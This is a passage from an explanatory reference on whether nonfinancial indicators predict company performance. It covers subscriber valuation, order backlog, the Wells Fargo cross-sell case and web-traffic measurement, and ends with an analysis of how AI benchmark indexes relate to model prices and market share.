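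*Do customer acquisition cost, retention and usage matter to firm performance and valuation?* (Livne, Simpson and Talmor, 2011) found a larger role for accounting numbers than earlier research on the same industry had. Among wireless companies from 1997 to 2004, basic accounting numbers helped explain the companies' market value, even though the industry was still changing fast. This fits the life-cycle theory that Talmor and Jorion had applied to internet companies.

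Simpson (2010), in *Analysts' use of nonfinancial information disclosures*, comes closer to testing predictive power. Between 1997 and 2007, analysts tended to underreact to wireless companies' subscriber numbers, average revenue per user and customer acquisition cost (what a company spends to win each new customer). If these figures can predict the errors in analysts' earnings forecasts, they contain information about actual earnings that the forecasts left out.

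### Customer satisfaction

Satisfaction scores measure the opinions of existing customers. In Wharton Magazine's *measuring non financial assets*, the accounting researcher David Larcker says that steps a manager takes to improve satisfaction may not affect profit immediately but will later. For this reason, companies had begun to write satisfaction scores into executives' bonus contracts.

Ittner and Larcker (1998), in *Are nonfinancial measures leading indicators of financial performance?*, tested whether customer satisfaction predicted later results for individual customers, branches of a bank and whole companies. Higher satisfaction generally went with better later results, but there were signs that the gains shrank at high scores. A later article by the same researchers, according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, describes a company that aimed for 100% customer satisfaction,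 then discovered that completely satisfied customers spent no more than customers who were 80% satisfied.

If spending rises with satisfaction up to a score of 80 and then stays flat, an improvement from 60 to 70 predicts higher sales, but one from 85 to 95 does not. A straight line fitted to companies with low scores would wrongly predict the same gain from both. Average scores can also hide this difference, because a company can raise its average by pleasing customers who are already content or by winning over those who are about to leave, and only the second is likely to bring in more money.

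The same summary reports that 70% of the companies Ittner and Larcker examined used measures that lacked statistical validity and reliability. These companies could not show that their surveys measured satisfaction or would give similar answers if repeated. Companies that had worked out how their nonfinancial measures were supposed to lead to financial results had higher returns on assets and equity than companies that had not. This is weak evidence that the analysis raised returns, because better-run companies may be more likely to do it.

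Differences in how companies measure satisfaction matter less in a study of a single company. Banker, Potter and Srinivasan (2000), in *An empirical investigation of an incentive plan that includes nonfinancial performance measures*, followed 18 hotels run by one company over 72 months. They found that customer satisfaction was associated with later financial performance, even after accounting for past financial results. The lag makes sense for hotels, because a guest who enjoys a stay in March may have no reason to return until autumn.

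Unlike the web-traffic studies, the hotel study used a demanding baseline and a long record. But it covers one company, and the hotels' satisfaction scores came from the same survey. An investor comparing satisfaction at an airline and a bank doesn't have the advantage of a single company or a shared survey.

### Valuing a base of subscribers

Subscribers have agreed to keep paying until they cancel, so a company can estimate how much its current customers will bring in. Retention is the share of customers who stay from one period to the next, and churn is the share who leave. A company that keeps 80% of its customers each year has an annual churn of 20%.

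Suppose each customer who stays brings in a yearly margin *m*, which is revenue minus the cost of serving them. If the retention rate is *r*, a customer's expected margin is *mr* next year, *mr*² the year after, and so on. A company values later money less, so it divides each year's margin by one plus the discount rate *i*, compounded over the years. The terms form a geometric series, and for *n* customers they add up to

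value of current customers = *n* × *m* × *r* / (1 + *i* − *r*)

*Customer Franchise* (Bonacchi, Kolev and Lev, 2015) uses this formula, which assumes that margins and retention never change. In an example from *Valuing Customers* (Gupta, Lehmann and Stuart, 2004), a customer with a margin of $100 a year, retention of 80% and a discount rate of 12% is worth 100 × 0.8 / 0.32 = $250. A common shortcut converts 80% retention into an expected stay of five years and values five full payments. This gives $360, which is 44% too high, because many customers leave before the fifth year and the later payments from those who stay longer are worth less today.

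A company earns the first year's margin when a customer joins, so a new customer's value is that margin plus the expected margins from later years, minus the acquisition cost. The table applies this calculation to two made-up companies with the same subscriber count.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 1 million | 1 million |
| Yearly margin per subscriber | $100 | $100 |
| Discount rate | 12% | 12% |
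| Acquisition cost per subscriber | $250 | $250 |
| Yearly retention | 90% | 60% |
| Value of current subscribers | $409 million | $115 million |
| Value of one new subscriber, after acquisition cost | $259 | −$35 |
| Subscribers to replace each year | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Yearly profit if the count stays at 1 million | $75 million | $0 |

Company A's subscribers are worth three and a half times as much as company B's. To keep its subscriber count steady, A spends $25 million a year replacing those who leave, while B spends $100 million, its entire margin. A forecast based on subscriber counts would give the two the same profit. The forecast would be even more misleading if the companies were growing, because B loses money on every customer it adds. McCarthy, Skiera and Fader explain in *Linking the Value of Customers to Enterprise Value* that new customers make a company more valuable only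 if their expected contribution exceeds the cost of acquiring and serving them.

Acquisition cost can mislead in the other direction too. Livne and colleagues found that it was probably a driver of a wireless company's value, even though the calculation subtracts it, possibly because some companies spend more to attract customers who stay longer. If company B spent an extra $100 per new subscriber and this raised its retention to 80%, a new subscriber would be worth $350 before acquisition cost, up from $215, and the $135 gain would exceed the extra spending.

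Gupta and colleagues estimated that a 1% improvement in retention raised customer value by 3% to 7%, while a 1% improvement in margin raised it by about 1% and a 1% improvement in acquisition cost raised it by only 0.02% to 0.3%. The formula gives similar results for retention, with a 1% improvement adding about 3.5% to the value of a customer base that starts at 80% retention and about 5% to one that starts at 90%. Retention was also the only input they could not take from companies' published reports.

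Their own test covered the credit card company Capital One and four internet companies, Amazon, Ameritrade, eBay and E*Trade, with quarterly data up to March 2002. To allow for future customers, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each company's customer numbers, so that growth sped up and then slowed towards a ceiling. Customer value came close to market value for Capital One, Ameritrade and E*Trade. Amazon and eBay had much higher market values than their customers seemed to justify, so they were either overvalued or had opportunities that the model left out. Amazon was among the world's ten most valuable listed companies by 2024, as Chen and colleagues note, which favours the second explanation for Amazon. However, the test compared customer value with share prices rather than later earnings, and five companies are too few to establish how well the method forecasts earnings.

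Bonacchi and colleagues used a larger sample and also tested future profit. They searched American company filings for "churn" and "arpu" (average revenue per user) and collected 576 quarterly observations from 31 companies between 2002 and 2010. The estimated value of a company's customers, which accounting rules kept off the balance sheet, averaged about 2.2 times the book value of its equity. Depending on the version of their model, an extra dollar of customer value went with 32 to 51 cents of extra market value. They take this as a sign that investors noticed only part of the value. A noisy estimate of customer value would also push the figure below a dollar, and they acknowledge that investors may have had a better estimate than theirs.

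Customer value predicted future profitability after allowing for current and past profits and analysts' forecasts, and it predicted the errors in those forecasts. It did so even when the regression also included subscriber count, margin and churn. Current net income had the strongest simple rank correlation with operating income over the next four quarters, at 0.61. Customer value relative to assets was next at 0.30, followed by the number of subscribers at 0.25 and margin per subscriber at 0.11. Customer data therefore added to a forecast from current profit but could not have replaced it.

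Churn had a positive correlation of 0.08 with later profit, although losing customers should reduce profit. A company's choices can affect several of these measures at once. For example, a price rise increases the margin on each customer but drives some customers away, so churn and profit may rise together for a while. The formula accounts for both effects, which is probably why it did better than its separate parts.

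The sample is small and includes only companies that chose to disclose their data, which large companies and those that analysts followed were more likely to do. Bonacchi and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but companies that don't disclose their churn may well have worse churn. Bonacchi and colleagues also assume that past churn will continue, which is another weakness. McCarthy, Fader and Hardie (2017), in *Valuing Subscription-Based Businesses Using Publicly Disclosed Customer Data*, argue that earlier models of this kind do not adequately reflect how customers arrive and leave.

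### Order backlog

Backlog is the dollar value of signed orders that a company has not yet filled. American regulators require companies to disclose it when it is material. At the end of 2000, Motorola had a backlog of $9.62 billion and expected to ship about 94% of it within a year.

Rajgopal and colleagues chose backlog for these reasons. If investors misjudged an indicator this close to payment, they would probably do worse with web traffic or satisfaction scores. Their sample covered 3,170 companies from 1981 to 1999, with 21,891 yearly observations. They estimated how next year's earnings depended on this year's earnings and backlog, all divided by the company's assets:

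next year's earnings = constant + 0.581 × earnings + 0.008 × backlog

Backlog therefore helped predict earnings beyond what current earnings could. For a company with $1 billion in assets, an extra $100 million of backlog predicts an extra $0.8 million in earnings. The effect looks tiny because backlog measures sales, and only a small part of sales becomes profit. The median company in the sample earned 2.6% on its sales, so $100 million of ordinary sales would bring in $2.6 million. Rajgopal and colleagues suggest that backlog adds less than ordinary sales because some orders never become sales and others earn lower margins.

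They then used share price movements when the next year's earnings came out to estimate how much weight investors gave to backlog. The implied coefficient was 0.039, nearly five times the actual one. Investors behaved as if the extra $100 million of orders would add $3.9 million to earnings, which is more than the median company earned on $100 million of sales.

That calculation uses data from the whole period, which investors at the time did not have. The second test avoids this problem by ranking companies on backlog each year and following their shares over the next twelve months. Buying shares in companies with little backlog and betting against those with a lot earned about 5.8% a year more than shares in companies of similar size. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns reduced this to 4.8%, and some excess return continued for three years. In the version published in 2003,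 Rajgopal and colleagues still concluded that the stock market gave backlog too much weight.

Stock analysts avoided this mistake. In a smaller sample of 11,259 observations, their forecasts gave backlog almost exactly the weight it deserved. Once a regression included those forecasts, backlog did not improve the prediction of earnings, but share prices still moved as if it did. Rajgopal and colleagues suggest that investors focused on the order figures without realising that the forecasts already included them. They add that companies could help by publishing the profit margins they expect on their backlog.

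The study assumes that orders mostly become revenue within a year. That is true of Motorola but not of the defence company Lockheed Martin, whose backlog at the end of 2000 was $56.4 billion, more than twice its annual sales. Lockheed Martin expected to fill only 28% of it within a year. Backlogs larger than a year's sales made up only 7% of the sample, so the average result may be right overall but wrong for companies like Lockheed Martin.

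*Order backlog and its association with fundamental analysis metrics and future earnings* reports that backlog predicted earnings better when a company's sales were falling, its assets were growing quickly, or it took longer to turn spending into cash. High backlog relative to sales predicted lower earnings. Backlog can grow because demand is strong or because production is slow, and a manufacturer that cannot deliver on time may face higher costs or lose customers.

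## What separated the indicators that worked from those that did not?

Most nonfinancial indicators can rise without any increase in what customers will pay. An order backlog, for example, can grow because a factory is slow. That cause is innocent, but companies have also chosen flattering definitions, withheld unflattering figures, and pushed staff so hard to raise a number that it lost its meaning. Measurement firms had less reason to flatter any one company, but their estimates contained large errors.

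### Choosing what to count

The case of the American bank Wells Fargo is unusually well documented because the bank admitted the facts in a legal settlement. From at least 2000 until 2016, it published a "cross-sell metric", the average number of accounts and other products per household at its retail bank. It told investors that selling more to existing customers was the cornerstone of its business. The metric was sensible in principle because households that use more of a bank's products usually pay it more in fees and interest.

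The bank changed the metric's definition in 2013, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true. It began to count global remittance accounts, which customers use to send money abroad, and did not tell investors. The metric rose by 0.11 products per household that year. The added accounts contributed 0.04, and the rest came from products that customers had not used for at least a year. The bank still announced a record in its annual filing.

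The bank also varied its description of the metric. Its 2014 and 2015 annual reports referred to products "used" by customers, although executives knew that customers did not use many of them. Debit cards, the largest category, could stay in the count for up to four years without a transaction.

In 2015 managers began to develop an "active cross-sell" metric that counted only products in use. They recognised that up to 10% of the accounts in the published metric had been idle for the previous 12 months. They considered releasing the new metric but never did, partly because investors might then ask about past sales practices. This kept bad news out of the figures that investors and researchers can study, as does dropping a metric once it starts to fall.

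Differing definitions cause trouble even when nobody means to mislead. In a CFA Institute survey, investors raised the concern that companies with similar business models report performance measures in ways that are not comparable.

### How targets distort a measure

The number of products per household is informative only while staff raise it mainly by selling people things they want. Once staff are rewarded for the number, they have a reason to find easier ways to raise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

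Wells Fargo judged branch staff by how many products they sold, and it raised their sales goals nearly every year until 2013. Thousands of employees responded by committing fraud or selling accounts that customers did not need. Some forged signatures to open accounts, then moved the customers' money into them so that the accounts qualified as sales. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300.

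Fake accounts also pushed up later goals, because managers rarely removed them from the sales figures on which they based the next year's goals. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products in a year, 100 of them fake, and has to sell 5% more the next year. If customers still want only 900, staff have to fake 150 to reach 1,050, which is 50% more fakes than the year before.

The distortion also affected the bank's customer satisfaction surveys. Some employees replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses, partly so that the surveys would not reach them.

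When the scale of the misconduct became public in September 2016, Wells Fargo lost about $7.8 billion in market value in three sharp falls. It later agreed to pay $3 billion to the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020) describes the cross-sell figure as a misleading performance metric.

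Many executives have a personal interest in such numbers. *What Companies Reward*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that just over half of the companies in two share indexes use both financial and nonfinancial metrics in their short-term bonus plans. An employer that ranks staff by the AI tokens they use takes a similar risk.

### Counting from outside

When a measurement firm does its own counting, the company being measured doesn't define the metric. But firms that measured web traffic disagreed widely. For December 2000, Media Metrix estimated that Yahoo had 52.0 million American visitors, while netScore estimated 81.3 million, or 56% more, according to MediaPost's *Just an Online Minute... Understated Numbers* (2001).

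Salon's *The Web numbers game* (1999) gives two reasons why Media Metrix's figures were incomplete. Its panel of 40,000 web users included only 7,000 who surfed from work, although by some estimates workplaces produced as much as half of all traffic. It also measured only American traffic, while up to 40% of a typical site's traffic came from abroad. The lack of foreign visitors can't explain the gap for Yahoo, because both figures cover only Americans, but the shortage of office workers could.

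A site's own records, by contrast, tend to overcount visitors. A site recognises returning visitors by a cookie, a small file stored in their browser, so anyone who deletes the cookie looks like a new person on the next visit. comScore (2007), which sells panel estimates and so has an interest in the result, found that 30% of American users deleted their cookies, on average five times a month. If they came back after every deletion, a site would count each of them as six people. Ten real visitors, three of whom delete cookies, would appear as 7 + 18 = 25, which matches comScore's maximum overstatement of 2.5 times.

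The social news site Digg counted 10.8 million American visitors in July 2007, while comScore counted 4.6 million and Nielsen 4.7 million. Digg's figure was about 2.3 times as high, so cookie deletion could explain the whole gap. The gap was too large for cookie deletion alone to explain at the Miami Herald, which counted 5.9 million visitors during the Haiti earthquake against comScore's 1.6 million, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Readers outside the United States may explain part of that gap.

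### Inflated revenue

Researchers judged indicators by whether they predicted revenue, but internet companies also inflated their revenue. *Determinants of Revenue Reporting Practices for Internet Firms* (Bowen, Davis and Rajgopal, 2002) examined two ways of inflating revenue in the 1999 filings of 272 companies.

Grossed-up revenue counts the full price of something a company only helps to sell. An online travel agent that earns a $20 fee on a $300 air ticket can report $300 of revenue and record the $280 it owes the airline as a cost. Its profit is the same as if it had reported $20, but its revenue is 15 times as high. Priceline, which sold air tickets and hotel rooms, reported $152 million of revenue for one quarter and kept $18 million after paying its suppliers.

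Barter revenue comes from websites swapping advertising space. Each site records the value of the space it gives up as revenue and an equal amount as advertising expense. Neither site earns any money, and neither's profit changes.

Of the 52 companies that had the opportunity to gross up revenue, 38 did so. An overlapping group of 125 had the opportunity to report barter revenue. Fifty of these disclosed that they reported it, and six said that they bartered but left it out of revenue. The other 69 disclosed nothing, so an outsider could not tell whether their advertising revenue included barter. Bowen and colleagues conclude that the practices were less widespread than press coverage implied, though common among companies that sold to consumers.

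The stock market gave companies an incentive to inflate revenue. Among loss-making companies that had the opportunity to use either method, each extra dollar of quarterly revenue was associated with about $36 more in market value. Companies that were spending cash faster, or that were discussed more on the Motley Fool's investor message boards, were more likely to inflate revenue. Most of these relations were significant only at the 10% level, in samples of 112 and 47 companies.

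Inflated revenue also weakens the evidence about web traffic. If a site's advertising barter deals grew with its audience, traffic would have predicted its reported revenue without predicting cash. American accounting rules for barter tightened in 2000, but companies could get around them by paying each other equal amounts for the advertising.

### Checking the link to money

Companies could have tested whether their own indicators led to financial results. In 2003 Ittner and Larcker surveyed 297 senior executives and found that fewer than 30% of the companies had built a causal model, which maps how one improvement should lead to another and eventually to profit. A restaurant chain might expect staff training to speed up service, and faster service to bring customers back. A summary on Management And Accounting Web reports that 23% of companies had built and verified such a model, but also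 that only 21% of the companies with models had validated them. The second figure would be about 6% of all companies, so the exact share is uncertain.

Companies that verified their causal models had higher returns on assets (2.95% higher, on average), but the models may not be the reason. In *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003) studied 140 American financial firms. Those that used causal models were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but using the models had almost no association with accounting results or share returns.

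The SEC's guidance on such metrics, published in the Federal Register (2020), took effect in the same month as the Wells Fargo settlement. It covers metrics such as subscriber numbers, monthly active users, average revenue per user and traffic growth. The SEC generally expects a company that reports a metric to define it and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how managers use it. If the method changes, the company should consider disclosing the difference, the reason and the effect, and should also consider whether to recalculate earlier figures. This should bring to light changes like Wells Fargo's undisclosed addition of remittance accounts.

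The guidance does not require evidence that a metric predicts anything. It covers the section of a regulatory filing where managers discuss results, so it does not apply to a private company's press release.

### Six tests for an indicator

The six tests below are this reference's own summary of the literature. None of the studies proposes them as a set.

1. The indicator improves a forecast based on past revenue or output. Wong and colleagues found that estimates of traffic growth did this for internet companies.
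2. It does so on new data, which the analyst did not use to fit the model. Schaer and colleagues applied this test to Google searches for video games, and the searches failed it.
3. It lies close to payment or finished work. Bonacchi and colleagues found that the estimated value of a company's paying subscribers predicted profit even after allowing for analysts' forecasts.
4. Its definition is stable, and someone other than the seller can check it. Bowen and colleagues found that even revenue could fail this test.
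5. It keeps its meaning when people earn rewards for raising it. Banker and colleagues studied a hotel company whose incentive plan included customer satisfaction, and higher satisfaction still went with better financial results later.
6. The relation survives a change in prices or market conditions. Demers and Lev found that the premium investors paid for marketing spending in 1999 had disappeared by the middle of 2000.

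Tests 1 and 2 measure predictive power directly. The other four help to judge whether that power will last, and they matter most when there is too little history to run the first two properly. Indicators closer to payment tend to predict better, but there are exceptions. App downloads predicted earnings even though they are often free, while order backlog, which is closer to payment, added nothing to analysts' forecasts.

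### The tests applied to unique visitors

A company could easily raise its number of unique visitors, the most widely quoted measure of web traffic. The online shop X10.com, for example, advertised through pop-up and pop-under windows, which open by themselves when someone visits another site. MediaPost's *Jupiter Media Metrix' Top 50* attributes 95% of X10's traffic to these windows. Between April and May 2001, X10's visitors rose from 15.3 million to 28.6 million, and it moved from 14th to fifth in Media Metrix's ranking of websites.

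According to MediaPost's *How Valuable is Pop-Up Driven Traffic?*, 73% of those 28.6 million people left within 20 seconds. Only 2.7 million clicked on the window or visited the site itself, and 1.2 million stayed for at least three minutes. At the $85 per monthly visitor that Excite paid for Bluemountainarts, X10's official audience would have been worth $2.4 billion, and the 1.2 million who stayed would have been worth about $100 million.

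X10's web traffic ranking depended heavily on whether pop-up traffic was counted. Techdirt's *Pop Ups Pay Off?* (2001) reports that X10 ranked fourth in Media Metrix's figures but 116th in Nielsen's, which left out pop-ups. Later that year, Media Metrix moved sites that got most of their traffic from pop-ups into a separate category. MediaPost reported that X10 would have ranked fifth in November under the old rule but dropped out of the top 50 under the new one.

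| Test | Evidence on unique visitors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improves on past revenue | Estimated growth in traffic improved revenue forecasts, but generally not those of analysts | Pass, against a weak baseline |
| 2. Works on new data | The favourable forecasts all date from 1998 to 2000 | Unproven |
| 3. Close to payment | A visit costs nothing, and most of X10's visitors left within seconds | Fail |
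| 4. Stable and checkable | Estimates for Yahoo differed by 56%, and a new counting rule removed X10 from the top 50 | Fail |
| 5. Keeps its meaning under reward | Advertising windows nearly doubled X10's count in a month | Fail |
| 6. Survives changed conditions | The link with share prices weakened in 2000 but remained, and the revenue forecasts end that year | Mixed |

X10 may have wanted sales more than a high ranking, so its case is not direct evidence of what happens when people are rewarded for visitor numbers. But it shows that anyone who wanted a high ranking could buy one.

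An investor could have seen two of the failures without any revenue history. Salon described the gaps in Media Metrix's panel in April 1999, about ten months before internet shares began to fall, and it was already obvious that visitors did not have to pay.

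## Do general benchmark scores say anything about value that a model's release date does not?

Newer AI models usually score higher than older ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, merged 4,605 benchmark scores into one measure of capability and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. A correlation of 1 would mean every model scored higher than all earlier models. AI revenue also rose over time, so a general score can help forecast value only if it contains information that the release date doesn't.

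### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A test that was hard in 2023 may be too easy to rank the best models of 2026, so Epoch AI links old tests to new ones through models evaluated on both.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

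expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index value of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates similar models well near its difficulty, but models far above it all score near 100% and models far below it all score near 0%.

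Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together, using only the scores. It then fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them and doesn't correspond to any amount of money or working time. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), just ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). The intervals overlap almost completely, so the new leader may not be more capable.

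Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The best models without this feature had improved by six points a year. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. Continuing from Claude Fable 5 at 14 points a year would have given about 168, so Fable 5.2 arrived roughly five months ahead of the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gives detecting such accelerations as one purpose of the method. A forecaster could have predicted all but about six points of Fable 5.2's score from its release date.

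### Saturation and training on the test

A benchmark loses information as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a single question tells the leading models apart:

discriminating power = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best models, and *φ* is a function that peaks when the two are equal. If every leading model can answer a question, or none can, the question doesn't help determine which model is better. If all of them answer the same 90 questions correctly on a 100-question test, the test is close to saturation, and a three-point lead comes from three of the remaining ten questions. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its release.

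The other term, *z*, measures exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. It rises when a question or a close variant appears in a model's training data, or when a developer tunes models to the test's format. At *z* = 1, the model may have memorised the answer. Easy questions are more likely to leak because they circulate more widely, so a leaked and partly saturated test depends even more on its few hardest questions.

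Epoch AI can deal with saturation by adding harder tests, but leaked questions can distort the links between old tests and new ones. Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models in a similar index, which has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's. Six of the nine that could be tested behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had trained on the questions. Models from different years also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the questions leaked. Developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others.

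### How much is left after the release date

In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of July 2026 to find out what benchmark scores have in common apart from their rise over time. Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic, including GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. Developers and testers run the economic benchmarks on fewer models, so the main analysis uses only the 96 of 421 model configurations that have all twelve scores. Each configuration is a model at a particular effort setting.

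The analysis uses factor analysis, the method that Demers and Lev applied to web traffic. In a three-factor version, the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share. Only the first factor explains more than random numbers would, which is a standard requirement for keeping a factor.

Release date explains about half of the variation in models' positions on the general factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu removed the linear trend in release date from each benchmark and repeated the analysis, and the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This suggests that the factor reflects more than release date, because otherwise its share would have fallen much further. But the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the change running from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, and the adjustment also removes some real progress.

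With the date trend removed, the four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. When Zhu forced the data into three factors, all four loaded mainly on the same one, along with a test of broad knowledge and a hard coding test that Zhu doesn't class as economic. The knowledge test's loading, 0.69, was higher than those of two economic benchmarks, so the factor is not specific to paid work.

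The clearest evidence that benchmark scores add information beyond release dates comes from Zhu's test, which hid one benchmark at a time. The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted the hidden economic benchmarks.

| Information used in the forecast | Variation in the hidden scores explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale of the model | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
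| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |
| The three factors plus other facts about the model | 80% |

A buyer can therefore predict a model's result on an unseen economic benchmark much better from its average score than from its timing and scale alone. Using several factors instead of one average improves the predictions only slightly. Squared error on the economic benchmarks fell by 0.037, with an interval of 0.019 to 0.055, on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks. Error fell slightly more on the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something special. The forecasts could also use the three economic benchmarks that remained visible, and Zhu did not test hiding all four together.

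Zhu uses benchmark scores to predict other benchmark scores and places economic impact outside the study's scope. The results can therefore show how benchmarks relate to each other, but not whether they predict economic value.

### Scores and prices

Prices are the easiest financial data to match with scores. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for text and coding models from 86 providers and compared models on sale in the same month. In the year to February 2025, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much per token. In the year to July 2026, it cost about 1.9 times as much. A more cautious treatment of measurement error gives 2.2 and 1.6 times. On either estimate, the premium over the weaker model's price fell by about half or more in a year and a half.

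The same relation is very poor at forecasting prices over time. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations. At the typical price premium for capability in that period, average list prices should have risen more than fourfold. They rose by about 11%, because new models were priced close to the models they surpassed. Zhu estimates that the capability-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, and other reasonable methods give 29% to 59%. Buyers therefore received most of the improvement, in the form of better models at similar prices.

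Claude Fable 5.2 fits both patterns. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked it first of 74 models on a separate general index. Its price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written was four times the median, and it was the most expensive of 73 models to run on that index, at $26.54 a task. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its price is lower than that of the weaker version it replaced.

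The size of the premium also depends on which benchmarks go into the score. When Zhu dropped the six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the typical premium for one standard deviation fell from 2.7 times to 1.6 times. Two indexes can therefore rank models almost identically but differ on how far apart the models are. This is a problem for Epoch AI's hope that an index point might one day translate into revenue, because the revenue per point would depend on the distances between models as well as their order.

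List prices are weak evidence of value. They leave out discounts, and developers may set them with benchmark results in mind, in which case prices and scores would be related even if buyers ignored the scores. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, whose work Zhu summarises, found that prices differed widely among models of comparable capability in usage data from the marketplace OpenRouter and from Microsoft Azure.

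### Scores and market share

Customers' choices are better evidence. OpenRouter resells access to models from nearly every developer, and a customer can switch models by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked 358 model versions on OpenRouter each week from February 2024 to October 2026 and matched them to a capability score built from benchmarks. After controlling for price, speed, developer and several other features, a version that scored one standard deviation higher than another in the same week had about 15 times the other's share of tokens.

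Their model also implies how fast a version loses customers when it stays the same and its rivals improve:

rate of decline in share ≈ 2.74 × growth in rivals' capability

If rivals improve by a tenth of a standard deviation in a month, the version loses about 24% of its share. Zhang and colleagues tested this formula on twelve kinds of use, from programming to translation. Without further adjustment, it matched the average rate of decline, including on data not used in the estimates. This is the closest thing to a financial forecast based on benchmark scores.

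But the version's age is a strong competing predictor. A typical leading version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its first month on sale, and about 96% within a year. A forecaster could apply that rate of decline to each new model without using benchmark scores. Rival release dates would add little to the forecast, since a version's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival came out and by 21% in the rare four-week periods when none did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to rivals mainly because newer versions from other companies picked up four fifths of the lost share. Their main equation also leaves out age, so part of the apparent effect of capability may come from customers trying whatever is new.

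Capability relative to rivals affects how customers divide their spending but not their total spending. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year. The median version still on sale after a year had lost almost all of its share of that revenue, but its own revenue was only 8% lower than at the start. An investor can learn little from these results about the size of the AI market in 2028.

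Scores also matter more for some uses than others. In programming, which makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, a leading version's share halved in nine weeks. Halving took seven months in role-play, and in translation the share did not decline, perhaps because older models already translate well enough.

Scores have not explained the largest change in OpenRouter's traffic. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which customers can use only through a provider's service, handled about 80% of tokens, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, while open models, whose files anyone can download, cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23%. The two traffic figures don't cover exactly the same closed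 models, but that is unlikely to account for such a large fall. Yet by Epoch AI's figures, the best open model trailed the leader on the index by about five points in both September 2025 and late July 2026.

Price may explain more of the change than scores, but the evidence is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a model's use varied little with its cost across the whole market. Customers kept using expensive closed models for demanding work and gave large volumes of cheaper work to open ones. If the cheaper work grew faster, the open models' share would rise even if no customers switched models.

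### Switching outside OpenRouter

Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's customers are the ones most able to switch providers, while large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly absent. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that among enterprise teams, by contrast, only 11% changed their model provider over one year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. A rival's higher benchmark score may persuade such a team to add a second provider, but seldom to drop the first.

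*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that customers kept using the open model Qwen2.5-72B after its developer had released better versions. One reason to stay with an older model is the work of switching, since a company would have to tune its instructions, check the answers and bring costs under control again.

Enterprise spending in 2025 did not follow the index. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model for all but about six weeks of the year, when Google led. Anthropic never led, but its share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 24% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Anthropic's strong reputation for coding could explain this, as could price or sales effort, and a general index measures none of these directly.

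The quarterly figures for 2026 don't match the index any better. OpenAI led the index until 9 June, yet Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic then took the lead, and its growth fell to 47% in the third quarter. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat in October and November, although its GPT-6 Astra held the record until Fable 5.2 came out, and its GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

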